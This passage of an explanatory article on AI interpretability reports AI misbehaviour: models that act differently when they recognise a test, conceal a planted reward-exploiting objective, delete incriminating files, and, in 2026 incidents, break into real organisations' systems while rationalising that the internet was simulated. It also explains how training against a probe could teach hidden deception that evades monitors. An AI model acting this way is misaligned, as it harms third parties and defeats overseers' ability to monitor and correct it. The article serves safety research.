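The secret-word models allow a cleaner test, because researchers can run the same text through several models that differ only in their secret. If the activation-to-text model is also the same each time, any difference in its answers must come from the activations. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes such a test with twelve models that concealed "moon", "ship" or "snow". NLAs trained on the original models named the secret at 14 to 27 percent of positions.

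Researchers also need to count how often the word comes up when it isn't the secret. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar experiment in which "book" appeared in 40 percent of the explanations for Qwen models with a different secret. Most other words rarely appeared by mistake.

For ordinary text, Lek and colleagues use pairs such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". They ask a language model who lent the book, once with the right explanation and once with the explanation of the other sentence. If the explanations don't specify who lent the book, swapping them makes no difference. Before the main training, the correct answer was about 2 to 3 times as probable with the right explanation as with the swapped one. Within a few hundred training steps, this rose to between 3 and 11 times. NLAs therefore learn to extract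 more specific information during training, although they also make up more details.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) proposes checking individual claims by training a new linear probe on the same activations. As with any probe, though, a match wouldn't show that the model uses the information.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these tools help to explain behaviour that nobody planted. In one example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30. Claude Opus 4.8 read the original conversation and had to predict whether an edit like this would change the behaviour. Access to Activation Oracles, NLAs or sparse autoencoders didn't improve its predictions, or those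 of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

A planted secret is easier to find because it stands out by not being in the text. The parameter names were in the text, and the predictor needed to know that they caused the mistake. Among edits that did change the behaviour, the cause appeared in the NLA's output in only 0.6 percent of cases. Karvonen and colleagues also found that Claude could guess the causes in the original NLA case studies from a description of the behaviour alone.

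Their test covers only behaviour that researchers can explain by editing the prompt. Anthropic most needs NLAs for cases that can't be checked this way, such as when a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. The test also left out steering, which would have come close to running the experiment itself. Still, the NLAs' failure where the answers are known is a reason to trust them less in cases that researchers can't check.

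In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) have since built tests closer to real audits, including tests of whether an NLA can reveal that a hint misled a model or that a model made something up without saying so. They reduced false claims by extending the method, in some cases to let an NLA use several layers and positions at once. All their test scores improved early in training, but some got worse with further training, so developers can't rely on reconstruction alone to decide when to stop.

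## How is interpretability used to check the safety of working AI systems?

Companies use interpretability to examine models before release, monitor them in use, and investigate incidents. Probes for known kinds of misuse already work well enough to run in commercial products. Tools that might reveal what a model believes or suspects have given weaker evidence, and companies use them only alongside tests and transcripts.

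### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic tested it on 100 scenarios designed to elicit misbehavior, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11 percent of them. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none, but in more than 80 percent its output included a remark that the scenario looked like a test. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, which ran separate tests, could not rule out that awareness of being tested partly explained the model's low rates of deception.

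Anthropic's interpretability team trained a sparse autoencoder on an intermediate version of the model and used it to compare an early version with the final one (*System Card*, 2025). On the tempting scenarios, a feature for fake or suspicious content showed the largest rise in activity. The team measured activity on the prompts alone, so the rise didn't come from the model's own remarks about tests. Some of it may reflect familiarity, since Anthropic had used very similar scenarios in training.

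They saw the same trend without looking at activations. For each possible next token, they subtracted Sonnet 4's score from Sonnet 4.5's and added the result to Sonnet 4.5's score, which exaggerated the differences between the two models. If "test" scores 2 in Sonnet 4 and 3 in Sonnet 4.5, the exaggerated model gives it 4. The exaggerated model more often remarked that it was being tested, and often did so earlier in its response.

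To find out whether the awareness affected behaviour, the researchers collected 14 directions that might represent it. Ten were autoencoder features, with labels such as "fictional content and entities" and "living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from pairs of short prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". For each pair, the researchers subtracted the activation at the last token of the second prompt from that of the first.

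They then reran the scenarios, subtracting one of these directions at every token. Subtracting any of the 14 made the model mention tests less often. The model misbehaved in 5 percent of scenarios or fewer for most directions, in none for some, and in 8 to 9 percent for the most effective. In one scenario, a compliance scan was about to expose the model's misconduct. The unmodified model refused to delete the incriminating files, without mentioning a test. It deleted them when they subtracted a direction for being tested, so the unmodified model may have been influenced by a suspicion of being tested that it never wrote down.

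### What could explain the 8 percent?

To check whether any strong disturbance would make the model misbehave, the researchers steered with ten randomly chosen features at the same strength as the other features. They saw no misbehaviour. If random steering caused misbehaviour in 8 percent of scenarios, the chance of seeing none in 100 would be 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000.

The directions might also represent something besides awareness, which is harder to rule out. If one of them mixes "this is a test" with "behave ethically", subtracting it would weaken both, and weakening the second might account for all of the misbehaviour. Anthropic considers this unlikely because the prompt pairs don't mention good or bad behaviour, but can't exclude it. The steering may also have damaged the model's reasoning. The steered model deleted the files without first discussing the decision, whereas a model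 that misbehaves without steering usually discusses it first.

The 8 percent also doesn't estimate how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves in real use, because the scenarios are designed to provoke misbehaviour and the researchers chose the steering strength to get the largest visible effect without garbling the text. On 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, steering raised the misbehaviour rate from zero to a few percent, compared with over 40 percent for Sonnet 4. The rate stayed at zero on a set of scenarios about financial crime. Awareness of being tested therefore seems to explain only part of the improvement over Sonnet 4.

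Steering shows that a direction can affect the model's behavior, but not how much it normally does, so the researchers also looked at 1,000 unsteered responses from an earlier version of the model. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the activity of four of the features predicted which were misaligned, but only slightly better than chance.

Anthropic found no evidence that the model was trying to fool its evaluators. Recognising a test may remind it of its ethical principles. When steered, the model mostly went along with harmful instructions and did not pursue goals of its own. But a company that sees only the model's score without steering would underestimate the risk.

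Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has pointed out that the sparse autoencoder gave no clear advantage in the steering. In longer automated audits, two directions stood out because they increased several kinds of bad behaviour. One was the autoencoder's feature for fake content, and the other came from the pair of sentences about fictional and real scenarios. Once researchers know which concept they want, two sentences may be enough to find a usable direction. The autoencoder's features were also only loosely related to the concept, since several concern fantasy or fiction in general. The autoencoder was more useful at the start, when it pointed researchers to a change that nobody had specified in advance.

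Researchers can check this kind of steering on models whose behaviour outside tests is already known. Hua trained several models to act differently during evaluations, so the steered behaviour can be compared with how they act outside them. Newer models still recognise tests. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 remarks on being tested much more often than earlier models did, and that its internal representations appear to largely distinguish tests from real use. The reported effects on its behaviour have so far been modest.

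### Searching for a hidden objective

An auditor of a real model doesn't know what there is to find, so in 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic practiced auditing a model with an objective they had planted. They trained it on invented documents about flaws in the system that scores a model's answers, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws and to conceal that it was doing so. The model also exploited other flaws that were described only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores.

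Four teams who did not know the model's objective had three days to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data found it. The fourth, which could only chat with the model, did not.

This is a fairer test of understanding than most, because the people who judged the explanation knew the answer and the people who proposed it did not. But the successful teams had access to both the model's internals and its training data, so the result doesn't show that the internals were necessary. A small fraction of the training data consisted of the invented documents, which described the flaws. A team could find the objective by searching for suspicious text, and some of the interpretability methods may have worked mainly as an indirect way of doing that. If an objective arose by accident in training, there might be no such documents to find.

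The exercise also used only one model, and that model did have a hidden objective. It therefore can't show how often the same methods would lead a team to conclude that a model has a hidden objective when it doesn't. A company would need to know that rate before delaying a release.

### How probes monitor a model in use

Monitoring is easier in one respect, because companies know many of the things they want to detect. A company could ask a second language model to read every request, but this might double its costs. A probe is much cheaper because it reuses activations that the monitored model has already computed. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Its results informed the probes that Google now runs in public versions of Gemini.

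To train a probe, the researchers run labelled prompts through Gemini and record the activation x of every token at one middle layer. The simplest probe scores each token by the dot product of its activation with a list of weights w, then converts the average score into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(average of w·x + b))

Training adjusts w and the constant b so that p is high for attacks and low for harmless prompts. In use, the company takes action if p exceeds a threshold.

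The average works badly on long prompts. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens. The ten in which the user asks for an attack each score 5, and the other 990 each score −1. The average is (50 − 990) / 1,000 = −0.94. With b = 0, this gives a probability of 0.28, so the probe would probably treat the prompt as harmless. The ten tokens alone would have given a probability of 0.99.

The probe could use the highest token score instead, which would catch this attack. But it would also raise an alarm whenever one harmless token scored 5, which becomes likely in a prompt of a million tokens. Kramár and colleagues' preferred probe averages the scores in every run of ten tokens and uses the highest average. The attack still scores 5, while a run with a single stray token scores only (5 − 9) / 10 = −0.4. The real probe also gives some tokens more weight than others, and combines ten such sets of weights.

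The table compares this design with others and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that the researchers prompted to classify the requests.

| Method | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Missed attacks in long prompts | Missed attacks in short prompts | Overall weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 0.5% | 99.1% | 13.7% | 6.2% |
| Weighted average over all tokens | 0.0% | 87.9% | 10.0% | 3.5% |
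| Highest token scores | 44.0% | 0.0% | 8.4% | 21.9% |
| Highest ten-token average | 1.2% | 3.0% | 8.6% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 6.1% | 8.6% | 2.0% |

The overall error weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare. If 100 of a million short requests are attacks, a probe that misses 8.6 percent of attacks and wrongly flags 0.7 percent of harmless requests will catch about 91 attacks and raise about 7,000 false alarms.

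A company can reduce the false alarms by combining the two kinds of classifier. The probe classifies the clear cases, and the uncertain ones go to a language model. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, the error was lowest when about 8 percent of prompts went to Gemini 2.5 Flash, though the error bars are wide. Some combinations did better than Flash alone at roughly one-fiftieth of its cost. The probe alone costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as Flash.

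The preferred probe was trained only on short prompts. Training a probe on long prompts as well gave a similar error, 2.4 percent, but cost 22 times as much because the activations no longer fit in the chips' memory. The researchers also searched for better designs with AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses language models to write and improve programs. It found a probe about as good as theirs, which is a small success for automation.

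These probes need labelled examples and a direction that works, but none of them explains how Gemini represents a cyberattack. Kramár and colleagues found that every method, including the language models, missed a substantial share of attacks in which people disguised their requests, and they don't expect their techniques to solve this. Security questions from people defending a system can look very much like attacks, and some set off false alarms.

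*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) identifies further limits. Its probe applies one fixed policy to one model, so a new policy or a new kind of harm requires new training data. Another language model labels the training data, so the probe can learn that model's mistakes. The paper studies people who misuse a model and leaves open whether probes would still work against a model that deliberately tries to evade them, particularly if developers also use the probe's scores in training.

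### Is written reasoning becoming less informative?

Companies also want to notice when a model misbehaves on its own initiative, and they mostly check for this by reading its chain of thought. Lindsey gives two reasons to expect this method to become less effective. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

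The finding about Mythos 5.2 weakens an inference that monitors rely on. If a model can carry out a complicated plan only by writing down the steps, a transcript without them is good evidence that there was no plan. It is weaker evidence if the model could have worked out the plan internally. The finding concerns an ability, and does not show that the model conceals anything.

A conventional probe can't easily fill the gap, because it needs labelled examples. Researchers can collect thousands of requests for help with hacking, but they have few confirmed cases of a model that suspects something without saying so. Activation-to-text models are attractive partly because they can describe a thought that nobody trained them to look for. Anthropic already runs some monitors built on such tools, but its team doesn't yet trust them as a primary defence. That caution seems justified, because the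 tools often invent details. They can still be worth running as a second line of defence if they sometimes catch what a reader of the model's text would miss.

### The cybersecurity incidents of 2026

On July 30, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The company found a fourth incident in August. All four happened during hacking exercises in which a model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The instructions told the model it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

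In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In its chain of thought it repeatedly described the internet as a simulation.

Anthropic at first took these statements largely at face value and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. In a fuller assessment, updated in September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. It now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

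Most of the support for this came from experiments on the text. The researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident without the surrounding context. The copies judged 79 percent of the evidence to come from real systems, while the model had clearly said this of only 1 percent during the incident. The researchers also replayed the moment before the model committed to the upload, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The model then wrote that its target might be real in about 88 percent of replays, up from 11 percent, but it went ahead about 45 percent of the time with or without the stronger signs. In replays where a line of output explicitly identified the host as being on the public internet, the model never continued by the same route, though in 22 percent of them it looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

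This evidence shows that the model's stated belief did not control its actions. The model might still have had doubts that it didn't write down, so the researchers examined its activations with two tools.

The template lens, or T-lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation just before a given word. In sentences that described the environment as simulated, words of uncertainty such as "probably" and "perhaps" were elevated at 11.6 percent of positions, compared with 8.2 percent in similar text. The second tool was a natural language autoencoder. The model explicitly referred to the environment as simulated at 234 points in the transcript. At 44 of these, or 19 percent, the autoencoder's explanation indicated that something was real, although nothing in the surrounding text suggested this. At one point, for example, the model wrote about a simulated payment page,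 while the explanation described a real one that had loaded.

Anthropic calls these results inconclusive on their own and only weakly suggestive. Caution is warranted because the model had just read the output of real websites, so its activations must have contained information about them. An explanation that describes a payment page as real might reflect what the model had read rather than what it had concluded. The 19 percent figure would also be easier to interpret if Anthropic had reported how often such explanations appear in simulated environments.

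The researchers also asked Mythos 5 whether its actions were harmful and examined its activations as it answered. In 103 of 2,430 answers that denied any harm (about 4 percent), at least three of five explanations described the model as rationalising. But the model was writing an argument for continuing, so a phrase such as "building a justification" might just summarise the text.

They tried to rule this out in the second incident, which involved an unreleased research model. They asked it 300 times whether it would continue if it knew that its target was real. In 225 answers it said it would not, but in 210 of these it continued anyway, usually arguing that the target was simulated. A stable signal of rationalising appeared in ten of the 210 answers, and in none of those where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. This comparison is weak if it rests on the other 15 of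 the 225 answers, because at a rate of 10 in 210 one would expect fewer than one signal among them even if the two groups did not differ.

The internal evidence was therefore inconclusive, but it provided hints that agreed with the other experiments on a question the transcripts couldn't settle. Some of those experiments also bear on the model's sincerity. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13 percent of its answers to follow-up questions, but in 27 percent when the researchers told it that the operators would not read the answer. Anthropic says it trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers most because researchers have the most experience interpreting them.

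In the third incident, researchers found a fairly clear explanation by editing the transcript, without examining any activations. Claude Opus 4.7 knew it was attacking a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. In replays, it kept interacting with the company's systems about 69 percent of the time, and a record showing that the company was years old made almost no difference. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the rate to about 23 percent, mostly for reading rather than attacks, and an explicit instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. The model's behaviour depended on whether it thought it had permission.

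Anthropic also used language models to search training transcripts for the origin of the biased reasoning. It found milder examples but no single cause.

### Which monitors would have noticed?

Anthropic tested its current monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth. New monitors that can stop a model in real time reliably caught the behaviour. But a monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Monitors that read the chain of thought can therefore fail either because a model leaves out the relevant thought or because it writes a misleading one at length.

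Anthropic's classifiers for cyber misuse include probes, which flagged more than 40 percent of the model's turns in each incident. The probes read activations, so they flagged the attacks despite the argument that the internet was simulated. But they also flagged many turns before the models reached the internet, when the models were doing what the exercise required. The probes detect hacking but can't distinguish an authorised exercise from a real attack. Anthropic therefore doesn't use these classifiers in cybersecurity evaluations, where the incidents happened.

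Ordinary testing before release had not revealed misbehaviour this severe. Anthropic has since recreated the situation in simulation, where Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of 150 runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every run with such an action, the model had written that the environment, or the people in it, were not real. This was true, which makes the results hard to apply to real systems.

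In the audit of Sonnet 4.5, the model behaved better when it recognised a test, whereas these models used the belief that they were in a simulation to excuse harmful actions. Subtracting a direction for "this is not real" would therefore make models like Sonnet 4.5 look worse, but might make these models look better. Auditors would need to run the tests with and without steering and check which way the behaviour changes.

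## Can interpretability improve training or yield scientific discoveries?

In one study, grandmasters got better at finding a chess program's moves after studying ideas that researchers had extracted from its activations. Similar work in medicine has produced a promising but still unconfirmed lead. Researchers also use internal directions to influence what a model learns in training. This partly works, but it can also change behaviour they didn't mean to change, and some forms could teach a model to hide a trait instead of losing it.

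### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, learned by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human player. It may therefore use ideas that no person has had. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for such ideas and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

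They began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves, since these probably involve something the program learned late. AlphaZero chooses a move by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The researchers compared the network's activations along the line of play AlphaZero chose with those along lines it rejected, and looked for directions that scored higher on the chosen line at every step. Among these, they took the one whose entries had the smallest total absolute value, which tends to make most entries zero.

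Suppose the activations are (3, 1) and then (4, 2) on the chosen line, and (1, 2) and then (2, 1) on the rejected one. The direction (1, 0) passes because the chosen line has the higher value along it at both steps, 3 against 1 and then 4 against 2. The direction (0, 1) fails because the chosen line has the lower value at the first step, 1 against 2.

This method produces many directions that are useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them twice. For each direction, they collected other positions in which it separated the chosen line from a rejected one. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20 percent of these positions, trained it on some of them and tested it on the rest. This step eliminated 97.6 percent of the directions. For those that remained, training on the direction's positions helped much more than training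 on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

The second filter selected for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each direction from the main patterns of activation in AlphaZero's own games, and again from those in human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the closer match, which removed another 27.1 percent.

Each grandmaster then solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and solved new puzzles based on the same three or four concepts. Nobody named or explained the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

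| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25 to 47 percent. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, since changes this uneven imply a standard error across concepts of at least 0.3. The gain is probably still real, but much less certain than the published standard error suggests.

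It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. The study included a comparison with random positions for the earlier version of AlphaZero but not for the grandmasters. Seeing a dozen strange solutions may simply have encouraged them to look for strange moves. The researchers acknowledge this possibility but think players this experienced are less susceptible to it.

One puzzle illustrates what was new. The grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square, while AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, and only then retreated to the same square. Because of that weakness, White could later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and come out better. Without it, White would have been lost. Provoking a weakness is an old idea, but the grandmasters found AlphaZero's use of such ideas "not natural". The researchers passed on the concept by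 example, and they can't say exactly what its puzzles have in common.

### Discoveries from biological models

A strong program can check answers in chess, but a claim about disease needs evidence from patients, and the best-documented case so far has only a little. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* examines Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model from the startup Prima Mente. Pleiades takes as input fragments of DNA that dying cells release into the blood, along with chemical marks on them called methylation. A classifier built on its activations can tell people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people.

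Goodfire expected methylation to be the main signal, because earlier research had linked it to the disease. Probes showed that the activations contained information about both methylation and the length of each fragment. To find out which the classifier relied on, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder and estimated each feature's effect on the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine closely followed fragment length.

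They then tested the idea without the model. They computed seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates, and kept the 11 that were most consistently useful in data from 81 people. A simple classifier using only these 11 numbers scored an AUROC of 0.78 on 25 people from a separate study. This means it gives a randomly chosen patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy person 78 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Classifiers based on methylation or on the fragments' cells of origin scored only 0.55 and 0.54.

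The finding therefore has some support outside the model, but with 25 people the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.56 to 0.95. The interval for methylation, 0.29 to 0.79, overlaps it considerably, so the advantage of fragment length could partly be luck. Goodfire also warns that length may reflect a difference in how the data were collected rather than the disease. The classifier was no better than chance on Parkinson's disease, which is mildly reassuring because it suggests the signal isn't general to brain disease. Tests on larger groups are under way, and GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, reports that Prima Mente is running studies that follow people over time.

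Goodfire's *Life Sciences* page calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model (a large general-purpose model). That claim is too strong, because the marker has not yet been confirmed and the idea wasn't entirely new. *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Alzheimer's Disease Genetic Research*, a 2025 review, describes a comparison that had already found different fragmentation patterns in the blood of people with Alzheimer's. A better description is Goodfire's more modest one, that interpretability helped the researchers decide which of many possible signals to test.

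More often, the features in biological models match things that biologists already know. Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* describes how Goodfire and the Arc Institute trained a sparse autoencoder on Evo 2, a model of DNA, and checked many of its features against established biological concepts. One feature marks prophages, which are viruses that have inserted themselves into a bacterium's genome. In *LAMBDA*, LeAnn Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026) tested this feature on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 known prophages. It worked well on some genomes and was noisy on others, averaging 0.636 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier trained on the same model scored 0.680, and the best conventional tool scored about 0.79. The feature's score is impressive given that it wasn't trained to find prophages, but biologists already have tools that find them more accurately.

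A model may also have learned only which things occur together. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Ihor Kendiukhov (2026) studied two models of gene activity in single cells. Depending on the layer, between 29 and 59 percent of their features matched entries in biological databases, but the models contained little information about which genes control which. In *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Kendiukhov switched off features and compared the effects with experiments that silenced real genes. The effects agreed in direction only 56.4 percent of the time. Intervening on a model shows what causes what inside the model, but biologists still have to find out whether the same is true of the cell.

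Features can be useful even when they reveal no new principle. In *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, Hou, Liu and Shen (2025) used laboratory data to select 1,404 features, out of 40,960, that relate to how stably a protein folds. Predictions based on these features had a median correlation of 0.61 with measured stability on new proteins, up from about 0.43 for the original model. Some of that gain must come from the laboratory data, which the original model did not have. They also used this method to design proteins intended to be more stable, but have evaluated them only by computer.

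### Basic findings that shaped later models

Basic research can also improve AI if a discovery about one model helps engineers design the next. Christopher Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, argues that this has happened many times. One example is induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and retrieve what followed it. State space models, an alternative to transformers, carry forward a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every word. This saves computing power but makes exact retrieval harder. According to Potts, the discovery of induction heads led to better models of this kind, such as H3 and BASED.

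Potts also cites register tokens, extra blank inputs that improved vision models, and a 2013 case in which Zeiler and Fergus used a new method for explaining image classifiers to find one that beat all others. In another example, analysis made scaling possible, which counters the objection that simple methods plus more computing power always overtake designs based on human insight. Early language models represented each word's position in a way that did not extend well to long texts. Researchers found the problem by studying the models closely and replaced the method with one that scales better.

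The induction heads example is more persuasive because the discovery came from research meant to explain a network. But engineers might have noticed from ordinary tests that their models were bad at retrieval. For position encodings, Potts relies on a broad definition of interpretability that includes informal analysis and trial and error. Nearly every improvement in AI counts under that definition, so the example is little evidence of the value of circuits or sparse autoencoders.

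Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, are less satisfied with the record. They point to a 2024 study by Mosbach and colleagues, which found that most citations of interpretability papers are not for a change to training, architecture or evaluation. Both accounts can be true if a few findings had a large influence and most had none. Orgad and colleagues also list successes, including a robotics project that traced poor performance to particular training demonstrations. After removing the harmful demonstrations, the project achieved the best results to date with 33 percent of the original data.

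In April 2025, an update made ChatGPT flatter its users to an extreme degree, and people have drawn different conclusions from this about interpretability's promise for training. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* argues that better tools could have traced the testers' vague sense that something was "off" to a specific change in the model. Potts observes that OpenAI found and fixed the problem by observing the model's behaviour, analysing its training and writing a new system prompt, apparently without examining any circuit.

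### Removing or adding a concept during training

Some newer methods use internal directions to control what a model learns. They address the common problem that the same training data can teach both a wanted and an unwanted trait. For example, in *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) translated harmful advice about extreme sports into French. They wanted to teach a model to answer in French, but training on such advice can also make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment.

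Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes the unwanted concept from the activations throughout training. It uses the same subtraction that removed all the anger from the toy layer's activation. The later layers receive only what is left, and the calculation that adjusts the parameters also excludes the anger direction, so the model can't improve its training score by using that direction. On real models, CAFT usually removes several directions at once.

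A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as sycophancy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, explains that the method needs only a description of the trait in words. Software uses the description to produce two contrasting groups of responses, and the vector is the difference between the model's average activations for the two groups. Developers can subtract the vector while the model is in use, or monitor it. In "preventative steering", they add it during training and remove it afterwards.

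Adding a vector for an unwanted trait during training can keep the model from learning that trait. Suppose the training examples show sycophancy at level 5 and the model starts at level 1. Ordinary training would push the model up by 4. If the vector supplies those 4 units, the model already matches the examples, so training doesn't make it more sycophantic. When developers remove the vector, the model returns to level 1.

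In practice the trait only partly goes away. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) trained three models on sycophantic answers and on answers with invented facts. Without steering, the models scored between 89 and 100 percent for the trait. The table shows the effect of the strongest steering and the share of harmful requests from the HarmBench test that got past the model's refusals.

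| Training data | Model | Trait, strongest steering | Harmful requests that succeeded, no steering | Harmful requests that succeeded, strongest steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | Llama 3.1 8B | 28% | 8% | 12% |
| Sycophantic | Qwen 2.5 7B | 60% | 20% | 14% |
| Sycophantic | Qwen 2.5 14B | 76% | 48% | 48% |
| Invented facts | Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 61% | 22% |
| Invented facts | Qwen 2.5 7B | 77% | 72% | 4% |
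| Invented facts | Qwen 2.5 14B | 70% | 91% | 6% |

The vector for invented facts had a much larger effect on refusals than on invented facts. Most of the change in refusals came at weak steering, when the models still scored above 96 percent for the trait. The side effect was welcome, and it may only have undone damage from the training data, which had made the models much more willing to help with harmful requests. But scores on a general knowledge test hardly moved, so a developer who checked only knowledge and the target trait would have missed the side effect. Results on other safety tests sometimes conflicted with those on HarmBench. On the larger Qwen model, for example, steering against sycophancy raised compliance with another set of unsafe requests from 42 to 59 percent. These are single runs, so the small differences may be noise.

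Riché and colleagues compared the methods on nine tasks that each paired a wanted trait with an unwanted one. Preventative steering was among the best existing methods at keeping the wanted trait while suppressing the unwanted one, and CAFT did worse on average. Their own method did better than either. It attaches a small set of parameters that already produce the unwanted trait, trains the model with them attached, then discards them. But the margins of error are wide, and the ranking varied a lot between tasks.

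### Training against an internal signal

A developer with a good probe for deception might use it in training, penalising the model whenever the probe fires. The model can avoid the penalty either by not deceiving or by representing its deception in a way the probe doesn't detect. For instance, if the probe reads the direction (0.6, 0, −0.8), the same information stored along (0, 1, 0) gives a reading of zero. The penalty is equally low whether the model is honest or hides its deception, so it doesn't favour honesty. If the data also reward successful deception, training favours hidden deception, which would leave the developer with a deceptive model and a monitor that no longer works.

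CAFT and preventative steering carry less of this risk because they don't reward the model for a low reading. CAFT is the riskier of the two because it blocks certain directions while the training data still favour the trait, so the model may learn the trait through other directions. Preventative steering is meant to remove the training pressure to learn the trait.

Research on a related method, inoculation prompting, shows that training can hide a trait from ordinary tests. Developers instruct the model to show the unwanted trait during training, then drop the instruction afterwards. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in 2025 that this cut one kind of emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 percent. But Riché and colleagues found that the trait often came back when a prompt shared keywords with the original instruction, copied its structure, or even told the model to do the opposite. The model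 had learned to show the trait under certain conditions. The basic form of their own method left fewer and weaker triggers, but a variant that kept more of the wanted trait left more of them. These results don't show that a model will learn to evade a monitor, because none of the models was under pressure to fool a probe.

As a safeguard, developers can keep some detectors out of training and use them only for checking, preferably ones that work differently from the detector used in training. They can also train a fresh probe afterwards. If it finds the concept where the old probe does not, the model has probably moved the information rather than lost it.

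A separate detector stays independent only if developers don't keep retraining the model until the detector finds nothing. Suppose each attempt has a 5 percent chance of leaving the behaviour in place but hiding it from the detector. Over 20 attempts, the chance that this happens at least once is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. A developer who stops the first time the detector finds nothing may well have hidden the behaviour rather than removed it.

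Behavioural tests should include prompts that resemble the training instructions, because Riché and colleagues found the hidden traits with such prompts. Developers can also disturb the model's activations during training and teach it to behave well anyway. Orgad and colleagues cite work by Casper and colleagues in which this method removed hidden triggers without anyone having to know what they were. Developers can use an internal signal more cautiously by tracing a problem to the data that caused it and correcting the data. The model is then under no direct pressure to change how it represents the problem, so the probe is more likely to keep working.

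## Has basic research produced tools that beat simpler methods?

Basic research has mostly not produced tools that beat simpler methods when researchers know in advance what they want to detect or change. On such tasks, sparse autoencoders, which took up much of the field's effort in 2023 and 2024, have usually performed worse than linear probes, prompts and fine-tuning. They have done better at finding things nobody had thought to look for, and in some 2026 results on steering they come closer to the simpler methods or beat them.

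### Why researchers expected sparse autoencoders to help

Researchers usually find the direction for a concept from labelled examples with and without it, so the direction can also include anything else that differs between the two groups. Suppose the angry texts in a training set average 2 for anger and 1 for capital letters, and the calm texts average 0 for both. The difference between these averages, (2, 1), is the direction. An angry text without capitals, (2, 0), and a calm text with many capitals, (0, 4), both have a dot product of 4 with it.

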